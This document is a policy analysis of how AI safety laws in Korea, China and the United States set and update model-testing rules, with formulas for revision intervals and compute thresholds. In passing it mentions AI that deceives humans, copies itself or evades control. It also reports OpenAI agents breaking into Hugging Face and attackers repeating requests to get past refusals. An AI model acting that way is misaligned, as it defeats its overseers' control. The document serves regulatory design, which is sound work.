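The ministry planned a later amendment on an even shorter schedule. It published the proposal on 21 May 2026 and aimed to apply it from 21 July, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). The proposal covered matters such as which groups count as disadvantaged in access to AI, so it doesn't show that a contested testing rule could pass in two months.

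Korea's legislature has also moved quickly. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) lists two acts that amended the AI Basic Act before it took effect. The January 2026 amendments included support for AI specialists and for the use of AI in the public sector. Such support is probably easier to agree on than new limits on developers.

### A duty without fines

The ministry refused to suspend the duties, but it is holding back the penalties. For at least a year, until January 2027 or later, it will generally not investigate or fine firms except in cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life or human-rights violations (International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*). A developer that skips its risk assessment during that time breaks the law, but the ministry is unlikely to investigate unless someone has already suffered serious harm, which is too late for a duty meant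 to prevent catastrophes.

The penalties will remain small after the grace period. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, a small fraction of the EU's maximum. Chambers lists only three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a local representative, and disobeying a corrective order. A developer that tests its model badly will therefore be fined only if it disobeys an order to correct the problem.

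*South Korea's Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the resulting framework "largely an empty shell". That is a fair description of the penalties, but developers of the largest models must still submit their results. The ministry can use these to learn how developers test before it writes more detailed rules, which is close to what Schuett and colleagues recommend. However, it would have to judge each report with little guidance from the law. For example, neither the act nor the decree specifies whether one attempt at each task is enough.

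### China's question banks

China regulates chatbots and similar services through its 2023 Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Article 17 requires a security assessment, and a standards committee sets the method. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes the committee's texts as supporting documents that make the measures more specific and practical.

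TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published a method for assessing generative AI services in February 2024. The method is in technical document TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Companies that file a service with the regulator should assess it by this method and submit a report. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, followed on 1 November 2025. State bodies and universities drafted both texts with developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei.

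Under both texts, a company builds its own bank of questions covering 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, defamation and copyright infringement. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each of 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions required, and the company can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. Testers then draw a random sample and check the model's answers.

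| Test | Minimum bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks | At least monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused | At least monthly |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused | No interval stated |

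The last test stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything. It includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as gender and health.

The sample size matters as much as the pass mark. A model that gives acceptable answers 88% of the time would pass a 90% test about 3% of the time on 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and about 47% of the time on 40. A rule that fixed only the pass mark would let a company improve a substandard model's chances of passing by asking fewer questions.

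### How firmly the texts require renewal

Neither text makes monthly renewal compulsory. Under TC260-003, a company "shall" update its questions in a timely manner and "should" do so at least once a month, but "should" provisions do not affect the overall result of the assessment. The minimum bank sizes are also recommendations. A company could therefore leave its bank unchanged for two months and still report that it had fully met the requirements.

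The 2025 standard puts the 90% pass rate in its main text but leaves the bank sizes, samples, refusal rates and monthly interval to an appendix labelled "for Reference". The whole standard is only recommended, as the "T" in its number shows. Its practical force depends on what regulators demand when a company files a service. In a note to its translation of the Standardization Administration of China's text, CSET says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release models.

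A drafter who copies this design should put the renewal interval in the binding part. The TC260-003 provision for companies that use a different method is also worth copying. It requires them to explain the departure and prove that their method achieves the same safety effect.

### New questions without a new rule

The bank sizes, sample sizes and pass rates are the same in both texts, which came into use 20 months apart. Over that period, a company that followed the monthly schedule would have renewed its questions about 20 times without anyone needing to amend a rule. For a drafter, the most useful idea in the Chinese system is that a standard can fix the testing procedure and require new test items.

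Writing the test questions into the national standard would have worked badly, because any questions in its May 2024 draft would have been public for about 17 months before the standard took effect. By contrast, TC260 turned its October 2023 draft into TC260-003 in just under five months.

Renewal also matters because the 2025 standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. A company that uses the same questions to improve the model and to test it contaminates the test.

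The hypothetical cyber law could adopt the idea by requiring at least 40 break-in tasks, none more than three months old. Tasks whose answers leaked would drop out at the next renewal even if the regulator did nothing.

Under the Chinese texts, a company writes the questions for its own assessment. TC260-003 also lets it carry out the assessment itself, provided that the responsible managers sign the report. A company could meet every numerical requirement by asking easy questions. An AI safety law should therefore have an independent party write the tasks, or at least choose the sample.

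Replacing a test's tasks can change how hard it is, even when done honestly, as may have happened when OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench. A fixed threshold of 20 solved tasks means little if each new set is harder or easier than the last. Evaluators could keep a few secret tasks in every set and compare how the same model does on the old and new ones.

### Prohibited content and dangerous abilities

Renewing questions about prohibited content every month takes fairly little work. Someone who knows the list of risks can write a question in minutes and usually judge the answer by reading it. A task that tests whether a model can break into software needs a program with a hidden flaw, proof that the task is solvable and a reliable way to score it. Renewing 40 such tasks every month would require 480 new ones a year, and SWE-bench Verified showed that even carefully reviewed tasks can be faulty. Tasks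 about biological weapons would be even harder to score.

The Chinese tests check how a model responds to questions, while a test for dangerous abilities checks what a skilled person could get it to do with repeated attempts and good tools. A model that refuses 95% of forbidden questions may still have the knowledge to answer them, and an attacker may find a way around the refusals.

A 90% pass rate would be far too low for dangerous help. An attacker could simply repeat a request until the model gave a useful answer. A much stricter pass mark needs a much larger sample. To show with 95% confidence that a model gives dangerous help in fewer than one case in 1,000, testers would need

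ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994

questions without a single failure. That is more than the 2,000 questions in the minimum Chinese bank.

### Chinese proposals for frontier risks

TC260-003 mentions more extreme risks. It tells companies to be cautious about AI that may deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the possible use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It includes no test for any of these risks, and the main text of the 2025 standard omits the passage.

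In November 2026, the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published a fuller proposal, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. Researchers at Chinese institutions wrote it, with contributions from Chinese companies and foreign experts. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and setting capability thresholds in advance. It also recommends that people be able to take over from a system, return it to an earlier version or shut it down.

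The report defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no compute threshold, because the frontier moves as technology and conditions of use change. A law using this definition could cover an efficient but dangerous model that Korea's Article 32 would not. But developers would find it harder to predict whether the law applied to them, so a drafter might combine a compute threshold with a power to designate other models, as the EU does.

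These are expert recommendations, and the report states that they do not represent any country's position. It also describes the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks as still poorly understood, which makes the capability thresholds it recommends hard to set.

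## State laws and federal bills in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models, and these leave most of the technical detail to developers. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have a regulator set minimum requirements and let licensed private verifiers propose the methods for assessing the largest developers. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed it or any competing bill.

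### What the states delegate

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but it doesn't prescribe any tests. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Ziosi (2026) explains that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, likewise argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

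That is a good argument against writing test protocols into law, but it doesn't justify letting a developer also decide how thoroughly to test. SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training, and it did not prevent the change. Under SB 53, a developer can make a material change to its framework without anyone's approval, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

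Ziosi lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces as it implements SB 53. However, the law gives no agency a general power to set minimum contents for frameworks, so officials can ask for more detail but have little power to require it. The law's definitions are also hard to change. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review each year whether terms such as "frontier model" still fit the technology, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

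New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's approach. New York delegates somewhat more, because a new office in the Department of Financial Services administers the act and can make rules to carry it out. This power gives the office a firm basis for specifying how to report an incident but a weaker one for prescribing a test, because the act leaves testing to the developer's own framework.

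Two California bills from 2025 dealt with outside checks on AI. As introduced, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules on independence, but it would not have set any test methods. The original version of SB 813 would have had the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify models using methods they proposed themselves, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act takes up the idea of private bodies that propose their own methods.

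### The FRONTIER Act's rulemakings

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Under the draft, an office of the Commerce Department would have developed metrics and voluntary guidelines for testing AI. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft's transparency and audit duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

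The sponsors then split up the draft so that fewer committees had to consider each part (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Obernolte introduced the safety provisions separately on 23 July as H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill has no expiry date, which is probably an improvement. A three-year limit would make Congress re-examine the law, but it would also end the duties if Congress ran out of time to renew them.

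The bill has three tiers of duties, and each tier adds to the one below:

- Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model it deploys and report serious safety incidents.
- A "large" developer must also publish and follow a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. To count as large, it must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years.
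- A "very large" developer must also hire a licensed independent verification organisation. The figures for this tier are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office calls this power "narrow", but the rules would contain much of what matters.

| Subject of the rule | First deadline | Later review |
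|---|---|---|
| Minimum requirements for safety frameworks | 180 days after enactment | At least once a year |
| Licensing of verifiers and minimum requirements for their assessments | 180 days | None stated |
| Which changes to a model or framework count as major | 180 days | None stated |
| Thresholds for compute, revenue and spending | None | At least every two years |

A new office would have to complete three notice-and-comment rulemakings in six months. Financial regulators missed many similar deadlines under the Dodd-Frank Act, so some of these rules would probably be late.

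The duty to have a safety framework starts one year after enactment, even if the minimum requirements aren't ready. Developers would then write their frameworks without them, much as they do in California. But a very large developer need not hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one that can take on the work. Even if the licensing rules were issued on time and the first licence was granted the next day, this duty would not take effect until about 18 months after enactment, and it would never take effect if the rules were never issued. The EU had to postpone its high-risk duties because standards were late, whereas this clause would postpone the American duty automatically.

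The minimum requirements for assessments are the natural place to set a binding minimum for testing effort. For example, the Under Secretary could require verifiers to check that developers give a model at least ten attempts at each task. A similar minimum for safety frameworks would cover developers that are large but not very large. This matters because the annual audit only checks whether a developer followed its own framework. If a framework requires one attempt at each of the 40 tasks in CY-1, the protocol from the invented cyber law, a developer that gives its model one attempt at each task passes the audit.

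The bill would also make it harder for a developer to weaken its framework unnoticed, because the developer would have to publish its justification for any material change within 30 days. As in California, the change would not need approval, but the framework could not fall below the federal minimum. A developer that failed to follow its framework could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of the violation.

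The regulator cannot add new kinds of danger to the bill's definition of "catastrophic risk", which is limited to three situations: a model helps develop or release certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control. A single incident must also kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion. The fixed list is a problem because changing it after enactment would take a new act. The sponsors already expanded it during drafting. The June version covered help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and by July they had added cyber weapons.

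Pressure to revise the FRONTIER Act continued after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing AI systems. If the bill let the regulator extend the rules to new dangers that met a stated criterion, Congress would not have to anticipate each one.

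### Thresholds that can only rise

The bill allows the Under Secretary to increase the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not to reduce them. The review every two years is likewise limited to deciding "whether an increase is warranted".

The sponsors' summary doesn't explain this choice, but several reasons are likely. As computing gets cheaper and prices rise, more harmless models and small companies will cross any fixed threshold, and a power to raise the threshold lets the regulator exempt them. Lowering the threshold would impose duties on companies that Congress had left out, which is a more political decision. Companies planning large investments also want to know that the law will not suddenly extend to them.

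However, the bill requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers all developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and no others, and to account for more efficient algorithms and changes in the cost of training. More efficient algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. The Under Secretary could therefore conclude that the threshold is too high but have no power to lower it.

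A simple calculation shows how soon this could happen. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with C operations, and better methods halve the computation needed for that ability every h months. The requirement falls below 10^26 after

t = h × log₂(C / 10^26)

months. If C is 3 × 10^26 and h is 12, t is about 19 months. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model without falling under the act, before the first two-yearly review was due. These figures are invented, and if efficiency improved more slowly the threshold would last longer, but the formula shows that a model only slightly above the line gives little warning.

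Copying a model can cost even less, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one and pass on many of its abilities. The bill's sponsors evidently had this in mind, because an emergency order against a model also applies to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But the definition of a frontier model doesn't count the computation used to train the original. A small copy could therefore escape the ordinary duties, and an emergency order would reach it only if the Secretary had already acted against the original and the order applied to the developer who made the copy.

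The bill counts fine-tuning and other later training towards the total, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by splitting its training into stages.

Even a justified increase in the compute threshold could be hard to reverse. If the Under Secretary raised it to 10^27 and then discovered dangerous models below that level, rescinding the rule would lower the threshold, and it isn't clear that the bill allows this. A regulator might therefore hesitate to make increases that would be sensible if they were reversible.

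The company-size thresholds also leave a gap. A developer counts as large only if it exceeds both the revenue and spending thresholds, so a company that spent $20 billion on a model for its own research but sold nothing would not need a safety framework unless an affiliate had enough revenue. This exemption makes little sense because the risks the bill is meant to cover include those from internal use. The Under Secretary could raise the revenue threshold but not lower it, so closing the gap would also take a new act.

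The size tiers already give small companies most of the protection that the one-way clause gives them, and that protection is the best argument for the clause. If the compute threshold fell, a small developer newly above it would have to publish model reports and report incidents, but would not need a framework, an auditor or a verifier. Congress could therefore let the Under Secretary move the threshold in both directions, with a floor of perhaps 10^25 operations. It could also allow individual models below the threshold to be designated on evidence of dangerous capabilities, as the EU does. The act would have to grant that power expressly because, as the Institute for Law & AI has warned, courts may not read it into vague wording.

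### Verifiers as rule-writers

The bill's most original provisions let private verifiers choose how to assess the largest developers. To get a licence, an organisation must submit a plan that lists its benchmarks, metrics and methods and explains how it will keep them up to date as the technology changes. The Under Secretary may grant the licence only after finding that every element of the plan is adequate and that the organisation is independent of the AI industry.

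Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this model, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods as the science advances, whereas a statute that named one test would lock in that test. This is a real advantage, because a verifier that committed in its plan to fresh tasks every three months could replace leaked tasks without rulemaking. The adoption time would then be only the time it took to write the new tasks.

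A verifier must report its assessment of the developer at least every six months. If the verifier concludes that new information or a newly discovered ability invalidates an earlier favourable finding, it must send a supplementary report within seven days. The developer then has seven days to respond, and the verifier has seven more to give its opinion. This supplementary process is much quicker than any notice-and-comment procedure, and it starts when new evidence appears rather than on a fixed date.

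The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence after finding that "evolution of technology renders the IVO's methods obsolete". This gives verifiers a strong incentive to stay current, but the penalty may be too severe to use. SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI abandoned, was popular across the industry. If every verifier relied on a similar test and it failed, the Under Secretary would have to revoke all their licences at once, leaving developers with no verifier, or avoid making the finding, leaving them with an outdated assessment.

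A better clause would let the regulator suspend the obsolete method and allow revocation of the licence only if the verifier failed to replace the method within a short period. The bill leaves some room for this, since the licensing rules must cover when corrective action is required. But revocation is mandatory once the Under Secretary formally finds a verifier's methods obsolete.

The rules also need to set out how a verifier can change its plan. A verifier can lose its licence for departing from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, or for following a plan that has become obsolete. The required section on keeping methods up to date should allow routine changes. A completely new method might still need approval, and the bill sets no deadline for that approval.

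Secrecy is easier under this system than under the EU's, where the public can obtain harmonised standards. The bill exempts assessment reports and supporting materials from freedom-of-information requests, and developers can remove sensitive details from the published versions. The exemption doesn't expressly cover the plans in which verifiers list their benchmarks, so verifiers should describe their procedures in the plan and keep the benchmark tasks in a separate confidential document.

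### What counts as acceptable

Verifiers would decide more than which tests to use. They would have to judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The definition takes account of both probability and magnitude, so one natural reading is

p × H < B

where p is the probability of a catastrophe, H is the harm it would cause and B is the model's expected benefit. If a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and the possible catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, this formula accepts any probability below 5%.

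No existing test can estimate p nearly that precisely. A score of 26 out of 40 on CY-1 shows that a model can break into some systems, but not how likely it is to contribute to a disaster. The benefit is also hard to estimate, and the bill doesn't specify how to weigh lives against money. Two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results. The formula also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, even if the people who benefit aren't the people at risk.

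How much danger the public should accept is a political choice, and Congress has made it only in outline. The Under Secretary could add detail through the minimum requirements for assessments, for instance by setting a maximum probability for the worst outcomes. Otherwise, private organisations would make the choice. That is a poor way to decide, although an American court might tolerate it because the government licenses these organisations.

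The bill also lets each very large developer choose its own verifier, so verifiers may compete by being lenient, especially if they have only a handful of potential customers. The Under Secretary is supposed to reject lenient plans as inadequate, but may not recognise them.

The bill has some useful protections against this. It requires rules on conflicts of interest and funding, and the Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether the verifiers were independent. The Under Secretary could also order an additional assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. If a second verifier tested the same model and got a very different result, the regulator would have much better evidence of leniency than from the plans alone. The regulator should order these assessments at random as well as after incidents, so that verifiers cannot predict when someone will check their work.

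Fathom describes verifiers as accountable for real-world outcomes, but the bill makes them immune from almost all lawsuits. The exception covers only deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. There is a reasonable case for some protection, since few organisations would assess catastrophic risks if one mistake could bankrupt them. But this immunity makes losing the licence the main penalty for careless work, so it is more important that the regulator can revoke licences.

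Developers face little pressure to act on a bad assessment. A developer must describe how it intends to respond to a verifier's recommendations, and the verifier must say whether the response is adequate. But the bill doesn't expressly require the developer to carry out the recommendations. Fathom itself wants the government to have more ways of making companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The simplest would be a power to order a specific correction by a set date.

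### Emergency orders and published methods

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary could renew an order by making a new finding each time. These orders are the only part of the bill in which the government might apply its own test method.

If the Secretary has published methods that bear on the danger, the Secretary must apply them before making the finding for a final order, and attach the results. Regulations must go through notice and comment, so the Secretary could probably publish, replace and withdraw these methods more quickly than regulations. But an outdated method left on the list could do harm. If the Secretary had published a version of CY-1 that allowed one attempt at each task, the assessment might show that the model solved only 4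 tasks, and the developer could cite this in court as evidence that the order was unreasonable.

A cautious Secretary might respond by publishing no methods, much as American bank regulators left generative AI out of their guidance on model risk. The bill would work better if it required the Secretary to explain why a published method did or did not give reliable evidence about the model. A provisional order doesn't depend on published methods or on such an explanation, so the government could still act quickly in an emergency.

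### Who writes the detail in rival proposals

Anthropic has shared a private draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that developers would test their models and publish safety plans, and outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review them. Registration may be a much weaker check than a licence that depends on the quality of an evaluator's methods. The department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and the judge would have to weigh evidence from tests that specialists dispute.

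The draft builds on a framework that Anthropic published in June, which would cover developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Because meeting either threshold is enough, the framework would include a well-funded company without sales, which the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers miss. Anthropic has an interest in the framework's terms because it would be subject to them, so Congress should look most carefully at the limits on government power.

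A group of senators discussed a more general approach in September. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), developers would have a duty of care, and the Secretary of Commerce could ask them to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the government could also block unsafe models and that the draft would override state AI laws.

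A "reasonable steps" standard would become stricter as testing improved, without amendment, like the EU's "state of the art" standard. It would also put the burden of producing evidence on the developer, which knows its model best. But without additional rules or guidance, developers would not know in advance how many attempts or which tools were reasonable, and the Secretary would need strong evidence to reject a plausible answer.

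Senator Maria Cantwell's framework requires developers to report material incidents promptly. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists the categories of incident, which include loss of control over agents, dangerous cyber capabilities and failures of critical safeguards. To comply, a developer would need to know when a cyber capability becomes "dangerous". Any bill based on the framework should therefore say who defines that term and how often they must review the definition.

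Other proposals rely on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would have NIST lead a process for testing and verifying models, and Representative Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act would have it develop and maintain standards for the secure use of agents. A public agency is more independent of developers than a private verifier they pay. But a single public process lacks the main benefit of competing verifiers, that each can improve its method without waiting for the others.

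The White House might resist some of these designs. In its March 2026 legislative framework, it opposed creating a new federal rule-making body for AI and favoured existing regulators and industry-led standards (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). The FRONTIER Act puts its new Under Secretary inside an existing department, which the White House may find easier to accept.

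### Federal rules and state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The sponsors aim this clause at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal AI law must override state laws because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing.

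One set of rules would be cheaper for developers to follow, but if federal law replaces state law, an outdated federal rule affects the whole country and no state can correct it. The one-way compute threshold makes this worse. States could not require incident reports about dangerous models below 10^26 operations, because the ban on state reporting rules covers any AI model. It is less clear whether they could require audits of those models, because the bill bars state audit rules on "catastrophic risks" but defines such risks as coming from frontier models, which are all above the threshold.

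Trahan has been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. A state could set a higher minimum testing effort if the federal minimum became too low. Developers would face more than one set of rules, but a mistake by a single regulator would matter less.

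All these proposals were still unsettled in December. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on his bill in November and a floor vote in December. Gold (2026) reported on 10 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that senators might introduce the bipartisan Senate bill the following week. By 29 September, talks on the bill had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. On 4 December, AP reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that there was no clear consensus on which core ideas a final law should include or whether it should override state laws.

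Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they will still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Some Republicans may be willing to negotiate. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk in the new Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. When the FRONTIER Act's sponsors reintroduce it, they could allow the compute threshold to fall as well as rise, and ensure that late licensing rules cannot postpone verification indefinitely.

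## Writing an update procedure that keeps pace

A regulator can keep a working test in force by revising the testing rule often enough, but only if the test method stays useful for longer than it takes to adopt the rule that names it. Otherwise, the law needs either a faster procedure or a duty that does not depend on a named test.

### How often to revise

Suppose a regulator chooses a method at month 0, the rule takes effect at month T, and the method stops being informative at month L. The rule is useful for L − T months. If T is at least L, the rule is already out of date when it takes effect.

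If T is shorter, the regulator can start a new revision every r months and choose a fresh method each time. The next rule takes effect at month r + T, and the old method fails at month L. To avoid a gap, r + T must be no more than L, so

r ≤ L − T

This is a simple illustration, not an established formula. Using FrontierMath Tier 4, a mathematics benchmark, as a proxy for a safety test, L is about 14 months.

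If adoption takes three months, the regulator must start a revision every 11 months. If it takes 12 months, the regulator must start one every two months, with about six under way at once. If it takes 36 months, the rule can never be current. Revising too rarely leaves gaps. For example, if adoption takes six months and the regulator revises the rule once a year, a working test is in force for only eight months in every 12.

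The number of revisions under way at once is T / (L − T), which is at most one when T is no more than half of L. A regulator that can manage only one revision at a time should therefore aim to adopt a rule within half the method's life. The table shows how often a regulator must start a revision if a method lasts as long as SWE-bench Pro (about five months), Tier 4 (14 months) or SWE-bench Verified (18 months).

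| Adoption time | L = 5 months | L = 14 months | L = 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Every 4 months | Every 13 months | Every 17 months |
| 3 months | Every 2 months | Every 11 months | Every 15 months |
| 6 months | Impossible | Every 8 months | Every 12 months |
| 12 months | Impossible | Every 2 months | Every 6 months |
| 36 months | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

The result is very sensitive to L when adoption takes about a year or longer, as it did in most of the cases observed in finance and product testing. If a regulator counted Tier 4 as failed from 12 June 2026, when Epoch AI corrected it, L would be just over 11 months, and a 12-month procedure would be impossible rather than just very demanding.

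The calculation also treats L as known, but it varies and nobody can predict it well. Suppose half of all methods last five months and half last 23, which still averages 14. With an adoption time of six months and yearly revision, half of the rules would be out of date before they took effect, and the rest would work all year. On average, a working test would be in force for six months in 12 instead of eight.

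The calculation also depends on the simplifying assumptions that a better method is ready whenever the regulator wants one and that the regulator chooses it while it is new. It further assumes that each method fails all at once, although a test that no longer works for the best models can still be informative about weaker ones.

### Deadlines and defaults

A deadline such as "The regulator shall list at least one protocol within six months" may not shorten T, because regulators often miss such deadlines and may well move a date if they have the power to. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required certain facilities that hold hazardous substances near water to prepare plans for worst-case spills by June 2027. National Law Review's *EPA Delays Clean Water Act Hazardous Substance Facility Response Plan Requirements* (2026) reports that the EPA has since moved the date to June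 2030 while it reconsiders parts of the rule.

A deadline works better if the act also specifies what happens when the regulator misses it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes such a default in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A state agency would have had to set new compute thresholds by January 2027, and the bill's own threshold of 10^26 operations would have applied until it did. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also set interim thresholds, including one of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

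For a test, the default could be "Until the regulator lists a protocol, developers shall use the protocol in Schedule 1." This avoids the problem the EU had, where duties had to wait for late standards. But a default that companies are comfortable with can last for decades, as OSHA's 1971 exposure limits have. To give developers a reason to press for a replacement, the legislature could make the default somewhat stricter than what the regulator is likely to choose, for example by requiring 20 attempts at each task.

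### Reviews by date and by evidence

A scheduled review clause could read "The regulator shall review each protocol every six months and publish a decision to keep, replace or withdraw it." Without the duty to publish a decision, the regulator could easily finish a review without deciding anything. The FRONTIER Act would require the regulator to publish a decision with reasons when it reviews the thresholds, but not when it reviews the minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

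Scheduled reviews also miss tests that stop working between review dates, so the act needs a second trigger: "If anyone submits credible evidence that a protocol no longer works, the regulator shall decide within 30 days whether to withdraw it." American chemicals law similarly lets anyone petition the EPA to start making a rule, and gives the agency 90 days to respond. One petition, described in Bergeson & Campbell's *Recent Federal Developments For February 2026* (2026), concerned three chemicals in laundry detergents and relied partly on a risk the EPA had identified in 2020. A right to petition is useful when outsiders think an agency has done too little with evidence it already has.

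The weakness is that the 90 days cover only the decision to start an update. If a regulator took one month to notice that a method had failed and six more to replace it, developers would spend seven months without a working test.

An earlier trigger can close this gap. If the regulator had been required to start a revision once any model solved a third of the tasks, Epoch AI's 38% result for GPT-5.4 Pro on Tier 4 would have given it months of warning. Such a trigger would not have detected leaked answers or faulty tasks, and a developer whose model scores higher because of a fault has little reason to report it. The act should therefore require developers to disclose any faults they find.

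### Expiry dates

An expiry date is meant to force legislators to decide whether to renew or revise a law, but the law can lapse if they don't act in time. From 2007, the United States required facilities with dangerous chemicals to guard against terrorists under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). The programme's statutory authority expired on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, but an objection in the Senate blocked it just before the recess, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023).

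The regulator had to stop inspections, and facilities no longer had to follow their security plans or report their chemicals. Facilities could also no longer check staff against the government's terrorist watchlist. The programme was still lapsed three years later, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*.

Outdated detail did not cause this, because the programme set 18 general performance standards and prescribed no specific measures. Critics did have a serious complaint, since government auditors had found that some requirements duplicated those of other programmes. The expiry date could have prompted Congress to remove the overlap, but instead the whole programme ended.

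Congress can also avoid the decision by renewing a power without reviewing it. The EPA's authority to charge fees for chemical regulation was due to expire in 2026. National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that Congress extended the authority until 11 December in a stopgap spending law and postponed the amendments it had been considering.

An expiry date is much safer on a protocol than on the duty to assess models. The rule could read, "A protocol leaves the list nine months after it takes effect, unless the regulator publishes evidence that it still works." If the regulator does nothing, developers lose the benefit of following an old test but must still assess their models.

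### Interim rules

When a test's answers leak, the regulator cannot spend months consulting before it replaces the test. An interim power could read "If a protocol stops giving reliable evidence, the regulator may suspend or replace it at once for up to six months." The Commerce Department's October 2023 rule on AI chips was an interim rule of this kind.

With an express power, an American agency would not have to rely on the narrow good-cause exception. The act should also exempt interim protocols from White House review, which is separate from public consultation and which Congress can waive.

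The other danger is that a regulator keeps renewing a temporary measure to avoid consultation. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers include a good safeguard against this. The Secretary of Commerce could not issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts were materially different. A similar limit would suit interim protocols, although the regulator should still be able to suspend a replacement that fails for a new reason.

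### Current versions and lapsing protection

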